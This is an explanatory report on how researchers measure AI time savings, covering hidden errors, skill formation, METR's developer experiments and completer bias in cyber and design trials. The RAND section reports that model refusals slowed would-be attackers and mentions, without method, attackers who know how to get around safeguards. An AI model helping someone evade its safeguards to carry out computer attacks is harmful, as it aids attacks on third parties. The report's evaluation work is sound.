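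Each accepted draft saves the time the task would take by hand, but hidden errors lead to an average of e × C in time lost later. The remaining savings have to cover the time spent on attempts and reviews. With 10% hidden errors in the example, the expert has to accept at least a third of the drafts to break even, rather than a sixth. At 20%, the average time lost later is 60 minutes, as much as an accepted draft saves, so the expert can't break even at any acceptance rate.

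Rare errors can matter just as much if each one wastes enough time. If only 1% of accepted drafts hide an error, the 20-minute saving still disappears when each error wastes 4,000 minutes, or about 67 hours. A trial with 100 accepted drafts would contain one such error on average and could easily contain none. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out catastrophic mistakes, which can do disproportionate damage in some fields. Their graders rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts as catastrophic, a category that covered dangerous outputs such as a wrong diagnosis.

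Work done by hand contains errors too. If 5% of handmade reports contain an undetected error that also takes up 300 minutes, the average time per report without AI, including errors, is 60 + 0.05 × 300 = 75 minutes. With AI, when 10% of accepted drafts contain such an error and the expert redoes the rejected half by hand, the average is 62.5 minutes. The saving is then 12.5 minutes rather than 5. A fair comparison needs the error rate in both arms, which researchers can measure by having someone check the finished work without knowing which arm it came from.

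### Why careless checking looks efficient

The calculation treats review time as fixed, but reviewers choose how carefully to check. Lijo models that choice. Suppose an error takes 5 minutes on average to find, 10 minutes to fix, and 600 minutes to deal with if the reviewer misses it. Catching an error then saves 590 minutes. If a share q of drafts contain an error, the first minute of checking finds one with a probability of about q ÷ 5. On average, that minute saves more time than it takes when 590 × q ÷ 5 is more than 1, which means q is more than about 0.85%.

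In this model, a better AI saves time but does not reduce errors in the finished work until its drafts are good enough to use unchecked. As drafts improve, a sensible reviewer spends less time checking them, so errors still get through at a rate of 0.85%. The exact result depends on Lijo's assumption about how people search for errors, but it could explain why a trial might find that a newer AI saves more time without changing quality.

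A reviewer who trusts the AI too much looks even faster. If the reviewer in the example believes errors are ten times rarer than they are, the measured time per task can be about 12 minutes shorter than for a reviewer who knows the true rate. Including the harm from the extra errors turns this saving into a net loss of about 33 minutes.

Lijo tested this with AI reviewers, which are easier to control than people. A Claude model checked short financial briefs of nine figures each, and 30% of the briefs contained a planted error. No errors got through when the instructions gave the true error rate. When they gave it as 3%, the model checked about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. By the time values in the instructions, the skipped checks saved 21 minutes per brief, but the missed errors lost 135 minutes per brief.

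The consultants who accepted GPT-4's wrong answer may have trusted it too much in the same way. They may also have had less reason to check it because they were advising a fictional company and had little at stake. Lijo points out that the published results are not enough to distinguish these explanations. Researchers could distinguish them by varying the consequences of a mistake for participants or by telling some participants how often the AI is wrong.

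### Speed and learning

People also learn by doing their work, and measures of time and quality can miss a loss of learning. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized trial run through a research programme at Anthropic. In the trial, 52 mostly junior software developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two programming tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. Those in the AI arm had a chatbot based on GPT-4o that could write correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the ideas they had just used.

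The AI arm finished in about 23 minutes and the control arm in about 25, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the AI arm averaged 50% on the quiz, while the control arm, which worked by hand, averaged 67%. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% reduction, but it is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the control arm's score. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill developers need to review AI-written code.

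Speed and quiz scores seemed to depend on how developers used the chatbot. Anthropic reports that the four who left all the coding to it were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes, and scored 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Four who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code took 31 minutes and scored 24%, so they neither saved time nor learned much. These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own way of working, so the differences may reflect the people as much as the method. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what the developers remembered later.

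Other studies point to the same distinction between getting help from AI and letting it do the thinking. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with help on request, then without it again. Those who put more effort into their own reasoning improved more. After the researchers accounted for that effort and for initial ability, how often people asked for help made no detectable difference to how much they improved. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces and argues that two programmers can produce the same work with AI even when only one has gained the skill. The study is observational, so it cannot establish that AI caused the difference.

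People do sometimes seem to learn from AI. In the customer support study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at chats during outages of the AI assistant. These chats were still about 15–25% shorter than those from before agents first had access, and the difference grew with the number of months agents had used the assistant. However, the researchers could not tell whether individual chats solved the customer's problem, so this evidence of learning shows only that agents worked faster.

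## Timing software developers: task selection, self-reports and parallel agents

Open-source software projects are a good place to test whether a time saving is real. Their reviewers decide whether new code is good enough to accept, so a developer gains little by submitting bad work quickly. METR has run two experiments with developers on such projects. In the first, published in July 2025, AI made experienced developers slower. The second, reported in February 2026, gave weak evidence of a saving, and METR warned readers not to rely on it. Between the two experiments, many developers had grown so used to AI that they no longer wanted to work without it, which is a problem for any trial that needs a control arm.

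### The first experiment

Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who already contributed regularly to large projects. On average, a project had 1.1 million lines of code and the developer had worked on it for five years. The developers chose the tasks themselves, mostly bugs to fix and features to add, and split up anything that would take more than two hours. METR paid them $150 an hour. On tasks where the coin flip allowed AI, they could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could use a search engine but not a chatbot or AI code suggestions.

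The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although every group METR asked for a forecast had expected AI to save time.

| | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
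| Measured | 19% more |

The experts had read a detailed description of the trial, and METR offered to pay them for accuracy. The developers knew far more by the end, after about 15 tasks each, but they still thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

Becker and colleagues used screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. They labelled 143 hours of video in steps of about ten seconds and analysed the 84 hours that passed their checks. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing instructions, waiting for the AI (4% of the total) and checking or cleaning up its output (9%). They were also idle slightly more often. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so much of the instructing and checking produced nothing they kept.

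Becker and colleagues found evidence for five of 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. The developers were too optimistic about AI. They also knew their projects extremely well, and AI slowed them more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complicated, the AI's output was unreliable, and the AI lacked undocumented knowledge about each project. The trial, with only 16 developers, was too small to confirm any one of these explanations.

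### Objections to the slowdown

Lack of practice doesn't seem to explain the result. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but AI slowed them by about as much as the others, and Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The trial also doesn't seem to have pushed people into using AI where they normally wouldn't. Some developers did report overusing it, but their slowdown was similar.

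The possibility that developers did more work when they had AI is harder to dismiss. They wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour on tasks where they had AI. The comparison of times is unfair to AI if the extra lines were useful tests or features, but fair if they were padding, which AI tools of that period produced a lot of. Developers who said AI had enlarged their tasks had a smaller slowdown than the rest, the opposite of what we would expect if extra work explained the slowdown, but Becker and colleagues still consider the question unresolved.

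The uneven split between the arms, 136 tasks to 110, could reasonably be due to chance, since a fair coin would produce a split at least that lopsided about one time in nine. Developers may also have quietly dropped some tasks after learning that they had to do them without AI. Becker and colleagues checked for this and found that developers who had dropped no tasks by accident had a similar slowdown, and that the tasks others dropped on purpose did not look unusual.

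One participant, the only active maintainer of a JavaScript project that imitates much of a web browser, later wrote an account of 19 work items, about half of them done with AI. Two of the AI items took far longer than forecast: one went from 30 minutes to more than four hours, and the other from an hour to four hours and 20 minutes. The developer wondered whether METR had been unlucky in its random assignment of tasks. But forecasts for the work without AI were also wrong, in both directions (a bug expected to take 20 minutes took six), and a trial averages over many tasks because single forecasts are so poor.

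The rest of the account mostly supports METR's explanations. The AI kept departing from the project's style, although neighbouring files contained plenty of examples to copy. It also tended to write web features from an outdated memory of the official standards instead of reading them. Without AI, the developer worked on familiar code, and the running screen recorder discouraged distraction. The developer's own reservation was that the trial tested working on one task at a time. A few months later, they would have written detailed instructions for all the AI tasks, set an agent to work on each and moved between them.

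Becker and colleagues do not present the 19% as a general measure of AI coding tools. They say the same tools could save a lot of time in small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that more reliable tools could save time even in the projects they studied.

### Why people overestimate the saving

A developer who finishes a task with AI has no record of how long it would have taken by hand. The developers in METR's trial recorded their hours accurately, but they had to guess this other figure to estimate the time saved. They may have based their estimates on how hard the work felt. Some told METR that working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor.

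In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared predicted and actual task times among 1,237 American adults, using 24 short tasks such as naming ten Olympic medallists or summarising an article. One group of 401 people only predicted how long the tasks would take, alone and with help. The other 836 did the tasks, either alone or with GPT-4o, while a hidden timer ran. People expected AI to save them 69 seconds per task, compared with only 17 seconds for a highly intelligent human helper.

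Participants' predictions for working alone were about right. With AI, the tasks took 58 seconds longer than predicted, which eliminated most of the expected saving. The overall difference in actual times was not statistically significant, though AI saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks. On a logic problem, people expected AI to save more than two minutes, but it added nearly two because they had to work through a long and confusing answer. GPT-4o took about three seconds to reply, and people spent the rest of the time writing prompts, reading answers and using them.

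People who had AI rated the tasks 0.6 points lower for effort on a seven-point scale, though they took about as long as people without it. Yu and colleagues suggest that the lower effort is why people overestimate the time saved. Their experiment doesn't test that directly, because the people who made the predictions never did the tasks and so never felt the lower effort. It also covers only predictions, whereas METR's developers were still wrong after doing the work. And the tasks were so short that writing a prompt could take as long as doing the work, so we can learn little from the experiment about how well people judge an agent that works for hours on something that would have taken them days.

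People with newer tools report much larger gains in surveys, such as the median threefold speedup in METR's survey of technical workers. Looking back to March 2025, the median respondent estimated that AI had increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.3. The first experiment, which was under way that month, found a slowdown, though it had different participants and used a different measure. Seven survey respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could see public results of the work of two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain.

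METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. They know about the first experiment, so they may have corrected for a real bias, or overcorrected. The sample may lean towards enthusiasts, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. METR notes that surveys generally report larger gains than field experiments, but most of the experiments used tools from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys came later. Some of the gap may therefore reflect real progress in AI rather than overestimation.

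### The second experiment

METR began a new experiment in August 2025 with newer AI tools, including agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten of the original developers returned, and METR recruited 47 more from a wider range of projects, including some smaller and newer ones. Together they contributed more than 800 tasks.

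With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

The change from 19% more time to 18% less may reflect differences between the studies as well as better AI. Six of the original 16 developers did not return, METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and the developers who took part had become more selective about which tasks to include. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it bases that view largely on conversations with them and calls its own data very weak evidence of the size of the change.

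### Missing developers and withheld tasks

More developers than before refused to join a trial that would make them do half their work without AI. One of the original participants told METR they were torn because they wanted to help but liked using AI. Those who refused probably expected the most from AI. If they were right, the trial underestimates how much time AI saves.

Developers who did join could still choose which tasks to submit. When METR surveyed them, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another said "my head's going to explode" at the thought of doing too much without AI.

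Suppose, for example, a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI cuts the time for six of them by 10%, to 1.8 hours each, and for the other four by 75%, to half an hour each.

| Tasks submitted to the trial | Time by hand | Time with AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 20 hours | 12.8 hours | 36% |
| All but two of the four best suited to AI | 16 hours | 11.8 hours | 26% |
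| None of the four best suited to AI | 12 hours | 10.8 hours | 10% |

Every figure in the last column is correct for the tasks in its row. Assigning tasks by coin flip makes the comparison fair only among the tasks a developer submits. Leaving tasks out can even reverse the result. If AI lengthened the six ordinary tasks by 5%, a trial of those six would find a slowdown, even though AI would have cut the developer's total time on all ten tasks by 27%.

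TFD used METR's data to roughly estimate the size of the bias. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. For the developer who seemed to gain most, it was 25%. TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing from the sample and resembled the upper end of those in it, which gave an overall saving of about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to produce a high figure, but they may still understate the savings on the withheld tasks. The two-hour task that would take 20 hours by hand represents a 90% saving, if the developer judged it correctly, and a sample that excludes such tasks can't show how common they are.

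Some developers submitted tasks but failed to finish those they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. This spoils the comparison even among the tasks that developers submitted. Suppose each arm receives three tasks that take one, two and six hours without AI, and AI halves the time each task takes. The developer finishes all three in the AI arm, at an average of 1.5 hours, but gives up on the six-hour task in the other arm. The two finished tasks there also average 1.5 hours, so the comparison shows no saving when the true saving is 50%. METR's adjustment for forecasts would correct this if the developer had forecast six hours for the long task, but not if the task had looked short and the developer gave up when it turned out to be long.

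Lower pay probably made all of this worse. A developer might put up with a dull day of working without AI for $150 an hour, but perhaps not for $50. METR thinks developers' rising expectations of AI did more than the pay cut to change which developers and tasks were in the study, but it can't separate the two effects because it cut pay while expectations were rising.

METR concludes that its estimate is likely to be a lower bound on AI's effect for these developers. The argument is sound for missing people, withheld tasks and abandoned tasks, as long as developers can tell roughly where AI helps. The first experiment gives some reason to doubt that they can, since those developers expected AI to save them time and it slowed them down. But they may have been wrong about AI in general and still right about which tasks suited it best. TFD found a larger saving where developers expected one,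 which suggests this.

### Parallel agents and the clock

In the first experiment, developers mostly stayed at the task while the AI worked. By late 2025, many started an agent and did something else until it finished, and some told METR they no longer knew how much time to report.

Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent, works on another task for 50 minutes and then spends 20 minutes checking the result. By hand, the task would have taken an hour. AI appears to have saved 50% of the time if the developer reports the 30 minutes of attention, but to have made the task take 33% longer if they report the 80 minutes from start to finish. METR's records could contain both kinds of answer, so the bias could go in either direction.

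Clearer instructions about what to record would not entirely remove the problem. Someone who keeps checking whether an agent needs help will probably work more slowly on their other task. The agent causes that delay, but the developer records it under the other task. If the coin flip assigned that task to be done by hand, the delay adds to the control arm's time and makes AI appear to save more time than it does. Timing single tasks also misses the gain from doing several at once, as with the customer support chats, so researchers have to count what a person completes in a day or week.

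### A different mix of work

Some developers told METR that they now took on different kinds of tasks, which suited AI agents. METR uses the name "Cadillac Task" for a task someone does only because AI has made it easy, such as building a dashboard that the project hardly needs. Including such tasks overstates what the developer gained. The missing tasks have the opposite effect, so METR's lower bound applies to the time saved on the developers' work and not necessarily to the value of that work.

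The same problem affects estimates for the whole economy. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) calculated that the chatbot Claude could raise productivity by about 17%. People regularly used Claude for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and it seemed to cut the time for each by 80%, which makes people five times as fast. Under a standard economic assumption, the gain is 0.11 × ln 5. METR objects that the 80% figure comes from tasks that people chose to bring to Claude. A secretary may use Claude only for the memos it writes well, but the calculation applies the 80% saving to every memo.

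Some developers in the second experiment reported differences in testing and documentation, which could bias the measured time saving in either direction. If they wrote more tests and documentation with AI, the measured saving is too small because it doesn't count the improvement in their work. If the code was worse, some of the saving will disappear when someone has to fix it.

### Replacing the design

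METR listed several ways to continue, including shorter, more intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay, so that developers accept working without AI for a few days. This should reduce withholding and dropping out, but it is expensive. At about two hours per task and $150 an hour, pay would come to about $74,000 for the 246 tasks in the first experiment, and about $405,000 for the 1,350 tasks that Lijo thinks are necessary to detect a 10% effect. METR expects costs to rise as AI improves, because developers in the control arm will have to do by hand what everyone else does with AI. The task that takes 20 hours by hand would cost $3,000 in the control arm, compared with $300 for two hours with AI.

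Another option is to randomize developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would no longer face random assignment on each task, and delays caused by an agent would affect only the AI group's times. But developers who dislike giving up AI for half their work are unlikely to agree to give it up for all of it, and those assigned to the control group would have a strong reason to quit. The results would also be less precise, because differences in skill between people would no longer cancel out, and METR's 57 developers would be split into two groups of about 28.

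Fixed tasks prevent withholding because everyone gets the same work. Earlier trials used this design, but METR had good reasons to move away from it. In the best-known Copilot experiment, programmers built a very basic web server. Becker and colleagues point out that this is unlike most of what developers do, and that the AI had probably seen many similar programs in training. A fixed task also removes the years of familiarity with the code that seem to have made METR's developers so hard to help.

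In November 2026 METR tried a version in which nobody had to work without AI. The pilot, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. All had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for training an AI model further. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

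This design addresses several of the earlier problems. Participants lose little by being assigned the older model, and the researchers count only active human time and compare times at equal performance. But METR learns how much one model adds over another, not how much AI adds to a person working alone. The ratio can also exaggerate a small difference in results. Suppose people with the older model make nearly all their progress in the first four hours and very little in the next four. People with a slightly better model could reach the same final level in half the time, even if the two groups' programs ended up almost equally fast. Speeding up a script is also unusually easy to score, because a computer can measure the result. Few of the bugs and features in METR's earlier experiments had a score that could rise hour by hour.

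Researchers using observational data don't have to persuade anyone to give up AI. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) examined a 19-day loss of access to Fable 5 that began on June 12, 2026, because of a US export control directive. Most Fable 5 users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 11 percentage points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of coding ability. Hua followed 297 of these developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and compared them with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

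The share of proposed code changes that became part of a project within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available (interval −1.4 to +4.3 points). In a second comparison, developers who upgraded from one Claude model to the next had 2.4% more changes accepted per week than those who did not (interval −4.9% to +10.2%).

Hua's title claims more than these figures can support. They are compatible with no gain, but also with 10% more accepted changes per week after an upgrade. The acceptance rate had little room to rise, because the Fable 5 users were already getting 93% of their changes accepted before the model came out. Acceptance was also a weak test of quality. In a sample of 2,019 changes, 95% were merged by the developers who wrote them, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. The median change was merged in under half an hour. The treatment was also mild,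 because former Fable 5 users named the model in only 27% of their changes when it came back.

Hua's results do not contradict METR's pilot, because Hua counted changes, not the hours spent on them. A developer who finished the same changes in half the time and did no further work would show no gain. The count also gives a one-line fix the same weight as a new feature. Becker and colleagues avoided such counts in their first experiment because developers with AI may split the same work into more pieces.

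Company records can show more of the development process. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the firms' software output rose by less. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and reviewers asked for revisions to a larger share of changes. A trial that timed only the writing of code would have missed that extra work. However, firms choose when to adopt AI and may reorganise or hire at the same time, so the comparison depends on the other firms being a good guide to what would have happened without AI.

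## Cyber trials, where many participants never finish

METR's developers could complete most of their tasks without AI, so a trial could compare how long they took with and without it. In a trial of computer attacks, most participants may run out of time before they succeed, and AI can change which of them succeed. If researchers average the times of only those who finished, they compare different kinds of people in the control and AI arms. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because it makes only the full arms comparable.

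### Comparing different people

Suppose a trial gives 100 people in each arm eight hours to break into a practice network. Without AI, the 20 most skilled succeed in two hours each. With AI, the 20 most skilled succeed in an hour and a half each, and 20 less skilled people also succeed, in five hours each.

With AI, the most skilled people saved half an hour, twice as many people got in, and nobody did worse. But the average time among completers rose from 2 hours to (20 × 1.5 + 20 × 5) ÷ 40 = 3.25 hours, so judged by that average, AI made people 63% slower.

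This error, completer bias, can also make AI look better than it is. Suppose that without AI, 20 people finish a task in two hours and another 20 finish in seven. With AI, everyone gets the same false lead. The faster 20 ignore it and still finish in two hours, but the slower 20 follow it and never finish. The average time among completers falls from 4.5 hours to 2, so AI appears to save 56% of the time even though it halved the number of people who finished.

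Medical statisticians call this problem truncation by death. A trial may measure patients' quality of life a year after treatment, but it cannot do so for patients who have died. *Causal Inference with Truncation-by-Death and Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) explains that the survivors in one arm may differ from those in another in ways nobody measured, so their outcomes are not comparable. For example, a drug that keeps very frail patients alive could lower the average quality of life among survivors.

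One remedy is to group participants by whether they would finish in each arm. Some would finish with or without AI, some only with it, some only without it, and some in neither case. Only people who would finish either way have two finishing times to compare. *Truncation by death in the sufficient cause framework* (2026) calls patients who would survive under either treatment "always-survivors" and notes that researchers cannot identify them without strong assumptions, because they see each patient under only one treatment.

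Researchers can still estimate a range for the time ratio among people who would finish with or without AI. In the example with 3.25 hours, if AI never stops anyone from finishing, about 20 of the 40 completers in the AI arm would have finished without it, but the records don't show which 20. They averaged 1.5 hours if they were the fastest 20 and 5 hours if they were the slowest, so the ratio is between 0.75 and 2.5. That range is too wide to show whether AI saves time, and it isn't valid if AI misleads some people who would otherwise have finished.

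### Counting the people who fail

In the same example, 80 people in the control arm and 60 in the AI arm were still trying when the trial ended. The researchers know only that these people would have needed more than eight hours. Statisticians call this censoring. The researchers can't calculate the true average finishing time, because each of these people might have succeeded ten minutes later or never.

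A cumulative success curve avoids the problem by showing what share of everyone in an arm has succeeded by each point in time.

| Hours since the start | Succeeded without AI | Succeeded with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 20% | 40% |
| 8 | 20% | 40% |

The AI arm is never behind, which is the correct conclusion and the opposite of what the completers' times suggest.

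Researchers can reduce the curve to a single number with the restricted mean time. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, describe the medical version as average survival from the start of a trial to a chosen time point. *Statistical Issues and Lessons Learned From COVID-19 Clinical Trials* defines it as the expected value of whichever is smaller, the time of the event or the time limit:

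restricted mean time = average of min(T, L)

T is the time a person takes to succeed and L is the time limit. Anyone who has not succeeded by the limit is counted as taking L. In the example, the average is (20 × 2 + 80 × 8) ÷ 100 = 6.8 hours without AI and (20 × 1.5 + 20 × 5 + 60 × 8) ÷ 100 = 6.1 hours with it.

The difference of 0.7 hours equals the area between the two success curves. The AI arm is 20 percentage points ahead between 1.5 and 2 hours, which contributes 0.1 hours, and again for the last three hours, which contributes 0.6. So most of the "time saving" comes from people who would otherwise have failed.

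Restricted mean time therefore falls both when more people finish and when people finish sooner, so very different results can produce the same figure. Suppose that, in a trial with an eight-hour limit, 80 people out of 100 finish in four hours without AI, which gives a restricted mean of 4.8 hours. If AI lets the same 80 finish in three hours, the figure falls to 4.0. It also falls to 4.0 if AI instead lets the other 20 finish in four hours too. A security agency would worry much more about 20 new attackers than about 80 existing ones who save an hour, so it needs the success rates as well.

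The measured saving also depends on the limit. With a limit of four hours instead of eight, the restricted means in the earlier example would be 3.6 and 3.5 hours, and the saving would shrink from 10% to 3%, because the weaker people succeed only after five hours. Researchers should therefore fix the limit before they see the results.

The Kaplan–Meier method, the usual way to estimate a success curve, assumes that people who leave a trial early would have gone on to succeed at the same rate as those who stay. That is reasonable for someone who leaves to catch a train, but not for someone who leaves because they are stuck. In a trial of ability, it is usually safer to count people who quit as not having succeeded by the time limit.

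Royston and Parmar proposed restricted mean time as an alternative to the hazard ratio, the standard measure in clinical trials of this kind. A hazard ratio compares how quickly people who have not yet succeeded do so in each arm, and it assumes that this ratio stays constant throughout the trial. That assumption would fail if a chatbot helped people a lot in the first hour and hardly at all afterwards. Restricted mean time does not require this assumption, so it suits trials that last days or weeks. Hong and colleagues used it in their laboratory trial.

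### RAND's trial with chatbots

The AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps people below expert level carry out computer attacks. Half of the 157 participants could use AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half worked without AI. They had eight hours for three attack chains, each a sequence of steps for taking control of a practice system.

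| | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Change in completion of the easiest chain with AI | +18 percentage points | +5 percentage points |
| Speed of completers with AI, relative to completers without it | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Equivalent time ratio | 0.45 | 0.71 |

The estimates for completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in speed.

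Almost everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI, but that is little evidence about small effects. If none of about 80 people in an arm succeeds, the true success rate could still be nearly 4%. A rate that low would hardly matter to an employer, but it could mean a lot of new attackers if many people try.

An 18-point gain could also be important even though chance might explain it. If the trial had 40 novices in each arm, and 20% completed the easiest chain without AI and 38% with it, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −1 to +37 points. That result would be consistent both with AI giving no help and with AI nearly tripling the success rate.

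AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift and suggests that AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both, rather than making them better at every step. An early gain may not improve the final result, because a person still has to complete the later steps.

Motivation complicates any measure of time. A novice who would have given up after an hour may keep trying for all eight hours with a chatbot's encouragement. If researchers recorded hours worked, this person would seem much less efficient, even though they got further. RAND advises companies to prepare for more persistent attackers, and persistent attackers spend more hours. Researchers could capture the progress by recording the milestones each person reached.

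Refusals also took up time. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse at least once, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. RAND's times therefore measure the models together with their safeguards. An attacker who had a model without safeguards, or who already knew how to get around them, would lose less time to refusals. Someone who gave up at the first refusal would get less help than the participants did.

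### What the figure of 2.2 can show

RAND's figure means that novices who completed a challenge with AI took a little under half as long as those who completed one without it. If the difference is real, it is evidence that novices' successful attacks take less time with AI, which could matter to a security team that relies on noticing an intruder within a few hours.

The figure of 2.2 doesn't show that AI would halve the time for any particular novice. More novices completed the easiest chain with AI, so the completers in the AI arm probably included people who would have failed without it. If those people were slower than the rest, as in the invented example, the figure understates the benefit to novices who could have succeeded without AI. If AI led some slow but capable novices to fail, the figure overstates that benefit. We can't tell which happened from the completers' times alone.

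The figure also does not apply to the harder chains. Almost nobody completed those, so the speed comparison must rest mainly on the easiest chain, and multiplying the number of serious attacks by 2.2 would be a mistake.

RAND suggests that the gap between 2.2 and 1.4 may mean AI improves novices' efficiency more than technical participants'. The gap in completion rates also fits this explanation, and the customer support study found the same pattern among agents. But AI seems to have changed the mix of completers more among novices (by 18 points) than among technical participants (by 5), so completer bias could explain some of the difference in speed. The completion rates are better evidence because they include everyone RAND assigned to each arm.

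### The same bias in a design trial

Completer bias can also affect workplace trials when a task is hard enough. Figma, which sells software for designing apps and websites, tested Figma Make, its own AI tool for creating and editing designs from written instructions. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) recruited 50 product designers and 50 product managers through an outside research firm and randomly assigned half of each group to use the tool. Everyone attempted the same three changes to a social media app: switching it to dark colours, adding an item to a settings menu, and building a comment panel that opened with a click. A moderator checked each design against a reference picture before stopping the clock, so participants finished a task only if they had done it correctly.

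Among people who completed the tasks, those with AI took 27% less time in total, or 20% less if each task counts equally. But AI also changed who finished, raising completion of the comment panel by 20 percentage points overall and by 38 points among product managers.

Only 56% of the 50 managers completed the panel. Given the 38-point gap in completion rates, about 9 of 25 managers finished without AI and about 19 of 25 finished with it. Roughly half of those who finished with AI would probably have failed without it. Managers who finished with AI took 15 minutes less on average than those who finished without it, but the two groups of finishers were largely different kinds of managers.

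This bias probably understates how much time AI saved. The nine or so managers who built the panel by hand were probably among the most skilled, and the AI arm was faster on average even though it included less skilled people. If the tool does so much of the work that skill hardly affects the time, the 15 minutes may be about right even for managers who could have finished by hand.

The comparison is much more reliable for designers, because at least 90% of them completed each task. Their estimated saving over all three tasks was also smaller. It was 7.5 minutes, or 17%, in one of the study's models, which was narrowly statistically significant, and about 3 minutes in another, which was not significant. Stewart and colleagues report the largest saving, 35%, for managers, the group in which AI most changed who completed the tasks.

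The completion figures also have a weakness, because Stewart and colleagues adjusted them for participants' backgrounds. After adjustment, they estimate that AI made designers 11 percentage points less likely to complete the settings menu, but only two of the 50 designers failed that task, so the unadjusted difference cannot be more than 8 points.

Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that the participants who finished may differ between arms, and advise reading the time saving together with the completion rates. For managers, the more important result may be that twice as many participants could build the panel at all.

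### Time saved on one part and spent on another

A trial can keep participants who fail in its results by letting everyone decide when to stop and then grading what they have learned. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) did this for reverse engineering, which means working out how a program behaves without seeing its source code. Security analysts use reverse engineering to study malicious software, and attackers use it to look for weaknesses.

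The researchers recruited 24 experts and 24 novices. Each person studied two small programs of about equal difficulty and explained in writing how someone could read a hidden text in each. AI was available for only one of the programs, chosen at random. Graders scored the explanations from 0 to 8, including incomplete or wrong ones. The AI models were GPT-4o and others from the same period, so the size of the effects may have changed since.

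Time alone would have hidden the difference between experts and novices, because people stopped when they felt they understood the program.

| Average over sessions with and without AI | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the first program | 65 minutes | 71 minutes |
| Time on the second program | 69 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Score on the first program, out of 8 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| Score on the second program, out of 8 | 4.2 | 2.5 |

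Basque and colleagues combined speed and understanding by dividing each score by the minutes spent. Novices averaged 0.04 points per minute without AI and 0.07 with it, a gain the researchers calculate as 98% from the unrounded figures. Experts showed no significant change. As with the office tasks, a higher rate could come from a better explanation, a shorter session or both.

The study also gives 0.06 as the novices' rate without AI, which would make the gain much smaller. However, the scores quoted beside that figure match the averages for all sessions, so the 0.06 probably covers work done both with and without AI.

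With AI, experts understood the programs no faster on average, but the time they spent on different parts of each program changed greatly. The researchers recorded how long people viewed each function, a section of code that does one job. With AI, experts were two to three times as fast on four functions that used standard, publicly documented methods, but took more than three times as long on two functions written specially for the test. A trial that timed only the standard functions would have reported a large saving.

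EURECOM, a French research institute that took part in the study, says in its summary that experts often "reinvested" the saved time in the unusual code. But the records would look the same if the AI had slowed experts down with bad advice about code it had never seen. To tell which happened, researchers would need to know whether the extra time helped experts understand those functions better.

There is some evidence that the AI gave bad advice. Three participants reported a nonexistent security flaw after the AI suggested it, and they spent more than three times as long as average on the functions involved. Participants who more often asked the AI to look for flaws also tended to score lower, though they may have asked because they were already stuck.

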